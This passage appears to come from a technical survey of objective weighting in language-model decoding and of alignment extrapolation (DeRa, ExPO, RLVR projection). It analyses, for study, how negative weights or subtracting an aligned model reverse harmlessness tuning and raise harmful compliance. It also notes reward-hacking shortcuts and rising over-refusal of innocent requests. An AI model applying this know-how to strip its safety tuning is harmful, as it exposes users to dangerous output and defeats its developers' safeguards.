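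PARM's result at (2, −1) would have no defined meaning, because its training has to determine what the weights do and covers only weights on the simplex. In GenARM, training determines each reward separately and the weight only multiplies it, so minus one times the harmlessness reward is a definite quantity even if nobody has tested that setting.

Suppose three networks convert the harmlessness weight w into a strength. The first uses w itself, the second uses its absolute value, and the third uses the larger of w and zero. The networks behave identically for all weights between zero and one, so training in this range gives no reason to prefer any of them. At w = −0.5, the strengths are −0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the weight would reverse harmlessness in the first network, promote it in the second and have no effect in the third. PARM's layer for the weights is linear, but its output affects a language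 model with many non-linear layers, so the final effect of weights outside the training range is just as uncertain.

Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) also use a single reward model in *UniARM*. They turn a written description of each objective into a vector and mix the vectors according to the weights. The mixture then scales and shifts the features inside the reward model. During training, they draw the weights from the simplex.

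Outside the simplex, this scaling can reverse a feature's sign, which never happens inside it. Suppose the mixture multiplies one feature by 0.6 when all the weight is on helpfulness and by 1.5 when all the weight is on harmlessness. The multiplier is positive for every mixture between these corners, but at (2, −1) it is 2 × 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.3. Later layers then receive values unlike those in training.

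Developers could train a network like this on negative weights too, but they would have to change the training formula. Xie and colleagues multiply each objective's loss, a measure of the model's errors, by the objective's weight, so a negative weight would reward larger errors without limit. Swapping the better and worse responses in each training pair would avoid this problem.

A negative harmlessness weight therefore has a predictable effect in GenARM but not in PARM or UniARM. Users of those two methods may still get harmful output.

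### Weights that change during generation

If a system changes its weights later, checking the starting weights is not enough. *MATO* (Luo, Vu and colleagues, 2026) lets users describe their objectives in plain language and give each one a starting weight on the simplex. As the response grows, the algorithm raises the weights of objectives that have earned little reward and lowers the others. It multiplies each starting weight by exp(−reward so far / tau), then divides the results by their sum. A larger tau keeps the weights closer to the user's choice.

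For example, suppose a user starts with weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on harmlessness. If the rewards so far are 2 for helpfulness and −1 for harmlessness, and tau is 1, the weights become about (0.31, 0.69). Positive starting weights always stay on the simplex. A weight of zero remains zero, so the algorithm cannot restore an objective that the user has switched off.

Luo and colleagues prove their formula only for positive starting weights. With the same rewards, starting weights of (1.5, −0.5) would become about (−0.18, 1.18). The harmlessness weight would change from negative to large and positive partway through the response. If the terms nearly cancelled, dividing by their sum would make both weights extremely large.

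Letting users write their own objectives also creates a risk that limits on the weights cannot remove, because a user can describe an objective that opposes caution and give it an ordinary positive weight.

### Learning the weights from a user's choices

Some systems infer the weights instead of asking users for them. *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) infers them from a few dozen pairs of responses in which a user has marked the better one. It starts with about 40 attributes, such as "concise" and "formal". For each attribute, it measures how much more probable a response becomes when the model's instructions mention that attribute. It then compares the results for the responses the user preferred and rejected.

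Drift allows negative weights, although Kim and colleagues do not state this directly. The only constraint is that the squares of the weights add up to one, so each weight can lie anywhere between −1 and 1. An attribute gets a negative weight if the rejected responses show more of it overall. One real user, who used language models to learn a language, scored 1.46 for "concise" and −1.19 for "old-fashioned" before the weights were scaled to meet the constraint. When generating text, Drift keeps the seven attributes with the largest absolute weights, which can include negative ones.

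Avoiding old-fashioned English is harmless, but the attributes also include "respectful" and "principled". A user who often prefers rude answers could get a negative weight on respect without asking for one. Kim and colleagues suggest using the learned weights to block instructions that could lead to harmful content, and also filtering the finished text. Blocking only attributes that sound harmful would miss negative weights on desirable ones.

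Drift also spreads probability over more tokens. The average entropy of the next token, a measure of this spread, rose from about 0.27 to 0.63 bits. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend a sampling method that excludes improbable tokens.

*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, by Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), directly tests what negative learned weights add. It compares a new method, Reward Basis Decomposition, with an earlier method, LoRe. Both represent each response as a vector and learn one or more directions in the vector space. Each direction gives every response a reward, and a user's total reward is a weighted sum of these rewards. LoRe confines each user's weights to the simplex. Reward Basis Decomposition computes each user's weights by adding a part shared by all users to a personal part, and the resulting weights may be positive or negative.

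Eldagla and colleagues first created 60 artificial users with known tastes. For 37% of the distinct response pairs, one user preferred the response that another rejected. With a single direction, LoRe predicted 50.9% of choices correctly, about the same as guessing, because it had to rank the responses in the same order for every user. Reward Basis Decomposition predicted 89.0% correctly because it allows negative weights, which reverse the order.

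With two directions, LoRe reached 88.8%. Eldagla and colleagues explain that signed weights on one direction, v, can express the same preferences as non-negative weights on v and its opposite, −v. For example, weights of 0.25 on v and 0.75 on −v give the same reward as a weight of −0.5 on v. Because LoRe learns its directions from data, it can learn an opposite pair unintentionally. Some users would then receive a reversed objective even though the weights remained on the simplex, so clamping the weights alone would not prevent the reversal.

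Eldagla and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the personal weights on two real datasets of people's choices between responses, Community Alignment and PRISM. On Community Alignment, removing the personal part for 200 users changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. For new users with only five marked pairs, learning personal weights was about 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared weights. Reward Basis Decomposition still beat LoRe by about 6 points, but the improvement came from the shared direction, and LoRe had largely memorised its training pairs.

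The comparison required corrections to LoRe's published code. A formatting error had made preferred responses look different from rejected ones, so LoRe could reach about 98% accuracy without learning what people liked. Fixing the error lowered its accuracy to about 59%.

The lack of benefit does not prove that people have the same tastes. When Eldagla and colleagues added strong artificial preferences to the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to about 83%, so the method can detect personal preferences of that strength but may have missed weaker ones. Their results also cast some doubt on how personal Drift's weights are. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, Drift did better than reward models trained on a few examples from the same user, but this may be partly because it captured preferences that most users share.

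Negative weights appeared in the real data. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the single-direction version to 200 Community Alignment users five times, for a total of 1,000 user fits. In 13 of them, the user's total weight was negative, so the model reversed every prediction it would otherwise have made for that user. Since the personal weights did not improve predictions overall, these reversals may reflect noise rather than unusual tastes. They were too rare to affect average accuracy, so a developer who checked only the average would miss them.

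When there are several directions, the learned weights would not reliably reveal such reversals. Flipping the sign of both a direction and its weight leaves every reward unchanged, so the sign of a weight has no meaning unless we know what its direction represents. Eldagla and colleagues therefore examine a user's combined direction. They interpret directions by comparing them with directions for named concepts, which they derive from example texts written by a language model.

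This comparison can also mislead. When two language models wrote examples of repetitive and non-repetitive text from the same instructions, the resulting directions for "repetition" had opposite signs. A developer using this method to check whether a user's reward opposed harmlessness would need to confirm the result with examples from several models.

The table summarises how each method treats weights.

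| Method | Role of the weight | Who sets it | Declared range | Effect of a negative weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | Exponent on a tuned model's probabilities | User or operator | Simplex, later extended to any weights that add up to one | Reverses the objective |
| Language model arithmetic | Coefficient, which the method divides by the sum | Whoever writes the formula | Any real number | Steers away from the attribute if the sum is positive |
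| Differential Preference Steering (Zhang and colleagues) | Coefficient on logits | Operator, by choosing gamma | 1 + gamma and −gamma, with gamma zero or more | Strengthens personalisation |
| GenARM | Multiplier on a separate reward | User | Simplex, as Lin and colleagues restate it | Reverses the objective |
| PARM and UniARM | Input to a network | User | Simplex | Undefined |
| Common-agency games | Cap on an objective's incentive | User | Zero or more | No solution |
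| MATO | Exponent that changes during generation | User, then the algorithm | Simplex | Can change sign partway through |
| Drift | Coefficient on an attribute | Learned from choices | Squares add up to one | Steers away from the attribute |
| LoRe | Coefficient on a learned direction | Learned from choices | Simplex | Cannot occur, but a learned direction may itself be reversed |
| Reward Basis Decomposition | Coefficient on a learned direction | Learned from choices | Any real number | Reverses the direction |

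## Strengthening an aligned model by extrapolation

Developers also use negative weights to improve a model. They combine an aligned model, tuned towards responses that people prefer, with the reference model it was tuned from. They give the aligned model a weight of 1 + alpha and the reference model a weight of −alpha, where alpha is greater than zero. If alpha is 0.5, the weights are 1.5 and −0.5. The combination goes further in the direction of the tuning without more training.

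These weights lie outside the simplex because one of them is negative. The negative weight is on the model before tuning, so it strengthens whatever the tuning rewarded and doesn't reverse an objective.

### Why extrapolating logits weakens the KL penalty

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, presented a method called DeRa that extrapolates logits. For each token, it computes:

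lambda × aligned logits + (1 − lambda) × reference logits

Lambda is 1 + alpha. A lambda of 0 gives the reference model, 1 gives the aligned model, and any higher value extrapolates.

By the earlier formula for a perfectly tuned model, dividing the aligned model's probability for a response by the reference model's leaves exp(reward / beta) / Z. Raising this ratio to the power lambda and multiplying by the reference probability gives:

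reference(y) × (aligned(y) / reference(y))^lambda = reference(y) × exp(lambda × reward(y) / beta) / Z^lambda

Z cancels as it does in MOD, leaving the formula for a model trained with a penalty of beta / lambda instead of beta. The left-hand side equals aligned(y)^(1 + alpha) × reference(y)^(−alpha), which is what the decoder calculates when it adds the weighted logits. An alpha of 1 therefore has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, and an alpha of 9 the same effect as dividing it by ten.

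As with MOD, this is exact only for whole responses and perfectly tuned models. Even then, weakening the penalty does not always improve the model, because the penalty exists to prevent reward hacking. Extrapolation helps if the original penalty was stronger than necessary.

### What DeRa found as its coefficient grew

To compare DeRa with retraining, Liu and colleagues tuned a small model to write summaries of 40 to 50 tokens. As they raised lambda to imitate a weaker penalty, DeRa earned about as much reward as models retrained with the corresponding penalties, and its summaries had similar lengths. DeRa also reproduced the bad effects of a weaker penalty. As the length reward rose, the quality of the summaries fell, as judged by PaLM 2, a larger language model. A model can earn this reward by copying the source text and stopping at the right length.

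A more realistic test used summaries of Reddit posts and a reward learned from people's choices. The aligned model had a beta of 0.1, so lambdas of 2, 5 and 10 corresponded to betas of 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. On 1,000 posts, PaLM 2 rated some extrapolated versions above the original aligned model. Models retrained with weaker penalties also beat the original, which suggests that its penalty had been too strong. In a version of the test that tuned the model with DPO, the best lambda was below 1, so its penalty was too weak and extrapolation would have made it worse.

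DeRa and the retrained models had similar win rates even at high lambdas. Liu and colleagues also measured how often each model assigned the better of two summaries a higher average log-probability per token, and on this measure the gap between DeRa and retraining widened as lambda rose above 1. Two models can therefore win about equally often while assigning quite different probabilities, so similar win rates alone do not show that extrapolation has reproduced the retrained model.

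Very high lambda values damaged the text. In one example, a version of PaLM 2 had to turn a list of arguments into prose without adding anything. At a lambda near 0 it added claims, and at 2 it kept to the list. At 5 it copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. Liu and colleagues also asked Zephyr, an open 7-billion-parameter chat model, how to make a fake credit card. It gave instructions at a lambda of 0 and advised against it at 1. At 10 it still warned the user, but words ran together and the sentences lost coherence.

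Extrapolation also did little to improve Zephyr's score on MT-Bench, a set of 160 questions whose answers GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The ordinary aligned model was already close to the best among lambdas from 0 to 2. Retraining Zephyr with twice the penalty, which aligns it less strongly, lowered its score only from 7.37 to 7.23 but raised its accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 12.7% to 30.0%.

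### Extrapolating parameters with ExPO

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment*, applied the same weights to the models' parameters. Their method, ExPO, calculates each parameter of a new model as:

aligned + alpha × (aligned − reference)

If tuning raised a parameter from 0.20 to 0.24, extrapolating with an alpha of 0.5 raises it further, to 0.26. The result is a single ordinary model that takes no more compute to run than the original.

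No exact formula links the new parameters to a weaker KL penalty, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Zheng and colleagues instead use a first-order approximation, which treats a curve as a straight line over a short distance:

quality(new) ≈ quality(aligned) + alpha × (gradient · change)

The gradient gives the rate at which quality rises with each parameter at the aligned model. The dot product multiplies each rate by the change that tuning made to that parameter and adds up the results. If the total is positive, a small further step in the same direction improves the model. Zheng and colleagues expect this to be common because the KL penalty and noisy rewards tend to stop training before quality reaches its peak.

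The approximation shows which direction to extrapolate in, but not how far is safe. Suppose quality is 1 − (x − 1.5)², with the reference model at x = 0 and the aligned model at x = 1, so that extrapolating by alpha moves the model to x = 1 + alpha. The slope at the aligned model is 1, so the approximation predicts that quality will rise by alpha. At an alpha of 0.5, the true gain is 0.25, the largest possible. At an alpha of 1 there is no gain, and at an alpha of 2 quality falls by 2, where the approximation predicts a rise of 2.

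Zheng and colleagues tested ExPO on twelve open models with 1.8 billion to 70 billion parameters. For each model, they tried alphas between 0.1 and 0.5 and kept the value whose responses scored highest on average with a reward model. None of the models had been trained with this reward model, so its scores were less likely to be inflated by flaws the models had already learned to exploit.

The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a version of GPT-4 compares each model's answers with a fixed set of answers from GPT-4. The judge tends to prefer long answers, so the benchmark also includes a length-controlled win rate that corrects for this. ExPO raised the length-controlled rate for all twelve models, by 0.3 to 4.5 percentage points. Tulu 2, a 70-billion-parameter model, gained the most, rising from 21.2% to 25.7%. MT-Bench scores also rose for every model, though often by less than 0.1.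 Zephyr's newer version gained only 0.04, consistent with the limited room for improvement that Liu and colleagues had found.

These results are from 2024 and cover models that were already weaker than the best of that year. They show that many open models were undertrained, which may not be true of models trained more thoroughly.

The gains on conversation did not always extend to other abilities. GSM8K accuracy fell in six of the twelve models, including one based on Llama 3 that dropped from 67.3% to 59.6%, but it rose from 11.4% to 27.3% in the newer Zephyr. Liu and colleagues had also raised Zephyr's arithmetic score by moving the opposite way, towards the reference model, so the direction alone does not predict the effect.

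### What ExPO amplifies besides alignment

Zheng and colleagues also tuned a reference model on different fractions of one preference dataset, then extrapolated each resulting model. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0.

| Data used | Plain, before | Plain, after | Length-controlled, before | Length-controlled, after | Chosen alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.0% | 11.5% | 9.1% | 14.7% | 25 |
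| 10% | 5.9% | 17.9% | 10.4% | 16.3% | 8 |
| 20% | 8.6% | 22.7% | 12.9% | 21.3% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 12.1% | 17.7% | 14.6% | 16.6% | 0.5 |
| 100% | 14.7% | 18.0% | 17.3% | 20.2% | 0.3 |

With only 20% of the data, the extrapolated model beat the model trained on all of it. Its plain win rate rose by about 14 points, but its length-controlled win rate rose by only 8.4, so longer answers probably account for part of the improvement. The same pattern appeared among the twelve open models, where the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 gained 10.1 points in plain win rate and 2.4 in length-controlled win rate.

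ExPO amplifies every change that tuning made, whether or not it reflects what people want. In the training data, the preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277, so a model could learn that longer is better. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the model trained on 40% of the data had learned this shortcut. Even a small alpha made its answers much longer, without a lasting rise in reward. Similarly, training on 20% of the data for more epochs, or with larger updates, improved the model slightly before extrapolation but lowered the best score that extrapolation could reach.

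The method also depends on how the two models are related. It worsened performance when applied to a pretrained model and a version of it trained on example answers, because that training had not aimed at human preferences. It brought no benefit for two chat models trained separately from the same base. When the two came from different base models, the output collapsed, because the difference between their parameters did not reflect any actual training from one to the other.

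### Extrapolating the training of reasoning models

In 2026, researchers have applied extrapolation to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether a model's answer to a math or coding problem is correct. Because this training is expensive, they have tried to predict its later stages from earlier ones. Here, alpha measures how far they project past the last real checkpoint (a saved copy of the model), and the subtracted model may be an earlier checkpoint from the same run.

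Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, justify extrapolation with the finding that most parameters, and the log-probabilities of most tokens, changed in nearly a straight line during training. They attribute this to noise, arguing that because each whole answer receives a single score, most of the individual updates cancel out and leave a steady drift in a common direction. When they added noise to ordinary training on example answers, the parameters also moved in straighter lines.

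Extrapolating the logits of a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised its average score over four benchmarks from 0.4479 to 0.4667, compared with ordinary training.

| Benchmark | Ordinary training | Extrapolated logits |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0.4193 | 0.4458 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 0.3135 | 0.3333 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 0.8803 | 0.8900 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0.1786 | 0.1976 |

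Wang and colleagues suggest that extrapolation continued the progress of earlier training while avoiding the damage that can occur late in a run. In another of their experiments, ordinary training reached 0.2857 on LiveCodeBench after 1,200 steps, which makes the programming result less impressive.

Performance improved at first and then declined as the parameters were extrapolated further. With checkpoints at steps 0 and 300, accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at a projection to about step 900, which corresponds to weights of 3 on the later checkpoint and −2 on the earlier one. Small errors in the estimated direction grew with the extrapolation distance until they outweighed the benefit.

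To limit these errors, Wang and colleagues alternated between real training and extrapolation. In the schedule with the least real training, they trained for 20 steps, then extrapolated 100 steps ahead. The model passed 0.38 accuracy on AIME 2024 after 180 real steps, compared with about 1,100 for ordinary training. Making each training update ten times larger instead lowered accuracy on the same test from 0.42 to 0.32.

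*You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (Wei, Zhu et al., 2026) uses all the early checkpoints instead of two. For each block of parameters, its method, RELEX, finds the single direction that accounts for most of the change so far. It measures how far the block has moved in that direction at each step, fits a straight line to these distances, and extends the line. The method discards movement in other directions, which is mostly noise.

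The comparison used three Qwen models, with only the first 15% of training for the two smaller models and 20% for the largest. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Full training | ExPO | Extrapolated logits | Extrapolated parameters | RELEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.4% | 27.2% | 25.0% | 28.3% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.3% | 39.8% | 36.7% | 40.3% | 43.0% |
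| Qwen3-8B | 47.1% | 41.7% | 40.7% | 43.7% | 46.2% |

RELEX beat the other forms of extrapolation throughout and beat full training on two of the three models. But its lead over full training is small and may partly reflect how the amount of observed training was chosen. For each model, the comparison used whichever of four amounts did best at step 500 on MATH, one of the six benchmarks.

That choice becomes critical when extrapolating over long distances. The next table gives MATH accuracy for projections to later training steps. Real training stopped at step 500, where Qwen3-4B scored 85.5% and Qwen3-8B scored 88.5%.

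| Model | Steps observed | Step 500 | Step 750 | Step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50 | 84.1% | 82.5% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 125 | 83.7% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 84.7% | 57.4% | 22.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 125 | 87.5% | 88.0% | 85.6% |

The projection for Qwen3-8B from 50 observed steps looked sound at step 500, but by step 1,000 it had fallen far below the model's score of 73.9% before this training. Observing more steps fixed the problem for Qwen3-8B but made it worse for Qwen3-4B. Developers therefore cannot assume that an extrapolation distance that is safe for one model is safe for another, even within the same family.

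Wei and colleagues also compared the smallest model's projected parameters with those from real training. At step 500, the projected change was 2.7 times as large as the real one and pointed in a different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.35, where 1 means the same direction. The projected model still matched full training on MATH, so matching on that benchmark is weak evidence that untested behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, also matches.

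### Logits or parameters

DeRa's logits have a direct mathematical link to the KL penalty, and an operator can change alpha for each request. But running two models doubles the time and memory. Extrapolating the parameters avoids this overhead by producing a single model, although it requires two starting models with the same architecture and a shared training history. Once a developer has built and released the extrapolated model, its alpha is fixed. Anyone running it sees an ordinary model with an objective weight of one, so checking objective weights at generation time cannot reveal the extrapolation.

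Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether combining parameters or combining logits gives better output. Liu and colleagues found that combining parameters worked on Zephyr but scored lower on MT-Bench than combining logits. Wei and colleagues found that extrapolated parameters beat extrapolated logits by about 3 to 4 points on all three Qwen models. The two studies used different tasks and extrapolated over different distances. Liu and colleagues went no further than a lambda of 2 in their comparison, whereas Wei and colleagues projected from the first fifth of training or less.

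Extrapolating parameters carries an additional risk at long distances, because changes in different layers multiply. A layer's output depends on its parameters times its input, and extrapolation changes both. Wang and colleagues show that this produces one term that grows with the distance and another that grows with its square. The squared term was negligible during real training. If it is 5% as large as the first term at the last checkpoint, it is 15% as large at three times the distance and equal to it at twenty times. Combining two models' parameters can therefore work well between the models but fail outside that range. The merged models that Shi and colleagues tested with negative weights collapsed.

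### Choosing the coefficient and recognising overshoot

Alpha has no standard scale. In experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the best value ranged from 0.1 to 25, probably because models trained on little data had moved only slightly from the reference model. For logits, the resulting penalty, beta / (1 + alpha), is more meaningful than alpha itself. An alpha of 1 reduces a beta of 0.1 to 0.05 and a beta of 0.01 to 0.005, which constrains the model much less.

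All four studies therefore use testing to choose how far to extrapolate. A developer can generate responses to a separate set of prompts at several values of alpha, starting at zero, and score them with a reward model that was not used in training. If the highest value tried scores best, the range was too narrow to show where improvement ends. This happened with seven of the twelve open models, for which Zheng and colleagues chose the maximum of 0.5. For reasoning models, Wang and colleagues recommend taking the earlier checkpoint from 20% to 30% of the way through the available training and the later one from the end, then tuning the extrapolation distance for each task.

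Overshoot may not show up in a single score, since extrapolation can exploit the scorer's weaknesses just as training can. Answer length is a useful second measure. If it keeps rising while the reward stays flat, alpha is probably amplifying a shortcut, as in the model trained on 40% of the data. Other signs in these experiments were copied passages, words running together, and falling accuracy on mathematics, which the tuning did not target. Liu and colleagues also suggest using extrapolation only to find a promising penalty, then retraining the model with it. This requires one training run, but the finished system no longer relies on the approximation.

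### Effects on harmful compliance and over-refusal

None of the four studies measured how often an extrapolated model complies with harmful requests or refuses harmless ones. The fake credit card example is a single prompt. ExPO raised the scores of all twelve models on TruthfulQA, but this benchmark tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Zheng and colleagues say that models need further safety training and moderation before real use. There is therefore very little direct evidence that extrapolation makes models safer.

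The formula shows what to measure. The table shows how extrapolating the logits would change three invented rates if each reply were a single choice between complying and refusing, as in the earlier examples.

| Behaviour | Reference model | Aligned model | Alpha 0.5 | Alpha 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complying with a harmful request, after tuning for harmlessness | 10% | 1% | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Refusing an innocent request, after the same tuning | 2% | 10% | 21% | 38% |
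| Complying with a harmful request, after tuning for helpfulness | 10% | 30% | 46% | 62% |

In the first two rows, extrapolation makes harmful compliance rarer but also makes the model refuse more than a third of innocent requests. A test of only harmful requests would show a clear improvement. In the last row, tuning for helpfulness had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests, and extrapolation strengthens this side effect too. Most of the models that Zheng and colleagues extrapolated had learned from general preferences, so extrapolation could have made them either more or less safe.

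Before extrapolating, a developer can test the reference and aligned models separately to estimate which way each rate will move. If tuning has already made a rate worse, extrapolation will probably make it worse still.

### Subtracting the aligned model instead

The formula works equally well with the two models swapped. In the first row of the table, the reference model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time and the aligned model 1% of the time. A weight of 2 on the aligned model and −1 on the reference model reduces compliance to 0.09%. Swapping these weights raises it to 55%, and a weight of 3 on the reference model and −2 on the aligned model raises it to 93%.

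In DeRa's notation, the exchange corresponds to a lambda of −1, which reverses the sign of the reward. Liu and colleagues tested only lambdas of zero or more, but an appendix extends their formula to several rewards with any real coefficients, including negative ones. A user can also weaken the model without a negative weight, since any lambda between 0 and 1 keeps both weights on the simplex and moves the output back towards the reference model. Zephyr explained how to make a fake credit card at a lambda of 0.

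Strengthening alignment and reversing it require the same two models, the final aligned model and the one from which preference tuning began. Zheng and colleagues had to leave out several well-known model families because their developers had released only the final model. Where both are public, anyone who can run them can do either by choosing which model to subtract. The weights are 2 and −1 in both cases, so the weights alone do not show whether the output will be safer or more harmful.

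## Reading the experiment with a negative harmlessness weight

Shi and colleagues tested the effect of subtracting the model tuned for harmlessness. As they lowered the harmlessness weight from 0 to −4, an automatic judge rated the responses more and more harmful. They concluded that a model tuned for a reward also learns the reverse of that reward. The test only partly supports this conclusion, because the responses were already harmful at a weight of zero and the helpfulness weight rose at every step.

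### How the test worked

The reference model was a copy of Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model made by training Meta's LLaMA on 52,000 example instructions. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) chose the same model for *Safe RLHF* partly because it gives both harmless and harmful answers, sometimes to the same prompt.

Shi and colleagues used DPO to tune two versions of this model on comparisons from BeaverTails, a dataset of paired responses to risky questions. They trained one version on labels marking the "Better" response in each pair, meaning the more helpful one, and the other on labels marking the "Safer" response.

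People had judged helpfulness and harmlessness separately. Dai and colleagues, who followed the same labelling method, give the example of a question about committing serious crimes, where a complete answer ranks higher on helpfulness but a refusal ranks higher on harmlessness. Tuning on the "Better" labels can therefore teach a model to answer dangerous questions.

Shi and colleagues picked 200 prompts at random from the held-out validation set and generated responses of up to 200 tokens with a greedy decoder. One automatic judge scored the responses for helpfulness and another for harmlessness.

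| Weights (helpfulness, harmlessness) | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Change in harmlessness from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 7.28 | −8.26 | |
| (2, −1) | 7.45 | −11.96 | −3.70 |
| (3, −2) | 8.59 | −13.47 | −1.51 |
| (4, −3) | 8.68 | −13.78 | −0.31 |
| (5, −4) | 7.49 | −14.88 | −1.10 |

In the paper's examples, the responses stay on topic at every setting and become more approving of the harm as the weights grow in magnitude. At (5, −4), spelling and grammar begin to worsen, and the average helpfulness score also falls.

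### What the harmlessness scores mean

The harmlessness judge is a cost model of the kind Dai and colleagues developed. People labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and also marked the more harmful response in each pair. From both kinds of label, the model learned to give harmful responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost.

Shi and colleagues do not explain how they turned costs into harmlessness scores. Since they describe lower scores as more harmful, the scores must be costs with the sign reversed. A harmlessness score of −8.26 is then an average cost of 8.26, which is well into the harmful range.

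At (1, 0), MOD runs the helpful model alone, so that model was already giving harmful answers to these prompts. The negative weight made a harmful system worse, so the test does not show that a negative weight can make a safe system harmful. It also does not show that keeping weights at or above zero would prevent harmful answers.

If one response's cost is d higher than another's, the cost model predicts that people would call the higher-cost response more harmful with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−d)). This probability is 97.6% for a difference of 3.70, the size of the first step in the table, but only 57.7% for a difference of 0.31.

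But the average cost in the table could rise because the model refuses less often or because its harmful answers get worse. Suppose every refusal had a cost of −10 and every harmful answer a cost of 15. The average of 8.26 at (1, 0) would then mean that 73% of responses were harmful, and the average of 14.88 at (5, −4) would mean that 99.5% were. The increase could therefore come entirely from fewer refusals. A count of harmful responses at each setting would settle this, but Shi and colleagues report only the averages.

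The step from (1, 0) to (2, −1), the mildest negative weight that Shi and colleagues tried, accounts for 56% of the total fall in harmlessness. This fits the log-odds example, where the chance of complying was already close to 1 at (2, −1). It would also fit a judge whose scores flatten out for very harmful text.

### Which weight caused the extra harm?

Each step in the test raised the helpfulness weight by one and lowered the harmlessness weight by one, so either change could have caused the extra harm. The "Better" labels favour complete answers to dangerous questions, so doubling the helpfulness weight might make the output more harmful even with the harmless model left out.

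Between (1, 0) and (2, −1), helpfulness rose by only 0.17 while harmlessness fell by 3.70. This suggests that reversing harmlessness had a larger effect than the extra helpfulness weight. The evidence is weak, though, because the reversal may also have made the answers less helpful, which would hide a larger gain from the extra weight.

Changing one weight at a time would separate the two effects. The general formula from Hamidieh and colleagues allows this because it gives the reference model whatever weight brings the total to one. The last column of the table applies this formula to the invented rates used earlier, where the reference model complies with a harmful request 10% of the time, the helpful model 30% and the harmless model 1%.

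| Helpfulness weight | Harmlessness weight | Reference model's weight | What changes | Chance of complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Starting point | 30% |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | More helpfulness only | 62.3% |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | Harmlessness reversed only | 82.5% |
| 2 | −1 | 0 | Both, as in the test | 94.8% |

The most informative control run reverses harmlessness and leaves the helpfulness weight at one. If its harmlessness score were near −11.96, the reversal would explain the first step. If it were near −8.26, the extra helpfulness weight would be the more likely cause. In the invented example, each change alone increases compliance, and the reversal increases it more, but the real models could behave differently.

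The approving tone of the printed examples is some evidence for the reversal. A more helpful answer to a dangerous question does not have to praise the harm, whereas tuning for harmlessness would probably have made such praise rarer. There are too few examples to tell how common the tone was.

### Does tuning for a reward also teach its reverse?

Shi and colleagues argue that nobody needs to tune an unsafe model, because tuning for harmlessness has already taught the model the reversed reward. The formula for a perfectly tuned model supports them. Rearranged, it gives the harmlessness reward of a response y:

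reward(y) = beta × log(harmless(y) / reference(y)) + a constant

The constant is the same for every response to a given prompt. Multiplying both sides by −1 inverts the fraction, so the two models' probabilities determine the reversed reward as exactly as they determine the original. DeRa with a lambda of −1 performs this reversal.

Suppose the reference model assigns two responses equal probability, and tuning for harmlessness makes the first 20 times as likely as the second. The reversed model then makes the second 20 times as likely as the first. Similarly, a person who can reliably pick the safer of two responses can also pick the more harmful one.

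The argument is weaker for real models because a decoder has to generate new text, not just rank pairs from a dataset. A reversed reward steers the decoder towards the responses to which the harmless model assigns the lowest probability, where small errors in that model's probabilities matter most. How well the reversal works therefore depends on what the model learned from tuning.

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares implicit rewards, calculated from a tuned model's probabilities as in the formula above, with explicit reward models, which output a score directly. The researchers trained both kinds on the same general preference data, starting from the same six language models, which had between 1 and 8 billion parameters. After they paraphrased or translated the responses, the implicit rewards usually ranked them less accurately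 than the explicit ones, which they attribute to the implicit rewards' heavier reliance on particular tokens. On mathematics and programming, the implicit rewards did about as well or better.

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) also found that the implicit reward from DPO consistently did worse than an explicit reward model, in models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. Since Shi and colleagues tuned their harmless model with DPO, that model may have learned, in part, which phrases safe answers contain, such as the apology at the start of a refusal. A negative weight would then mainly suppress those phrases.

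This limits the claim, but it does not make negative weights much safer. Alpaca-7B could already answer dangerous questions. Suppressing the usual words of refusal may be enough to make such a model give harmful answers, even if the harmless model has learned very little about what makes an answer dangerous.

A more reassuring limit is that a model can recognise an answer without being able to produce it. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a small model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are round trips through a network that visit every point exactly once. Its implicit reward distinguished valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of the test pairs, but the model did not produce a single valid route when asked to write them. Similarly, a reversed harmlessness reward may favour dangerous answers that none of the combined models can write. A negative weight makes the models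 more likely to give dangerous information, but it cannot add information that none of them has learned.

Researchers could test the claim directly without making a harmful model. For example, they could subtract Tsoi and Dönmez's high-verbosity model from its reference model and check how closely the result matches the low-verbosity model.

### Why merged parameters failed

Shi and colleagues also tried negative weights with parameter merging. They report that the merged models stopped giving meaningful responses once the harmlessness weight reached −2, which implies the text was still readable at (2, −1). Their example at (5, −4) repeats one word over and over.

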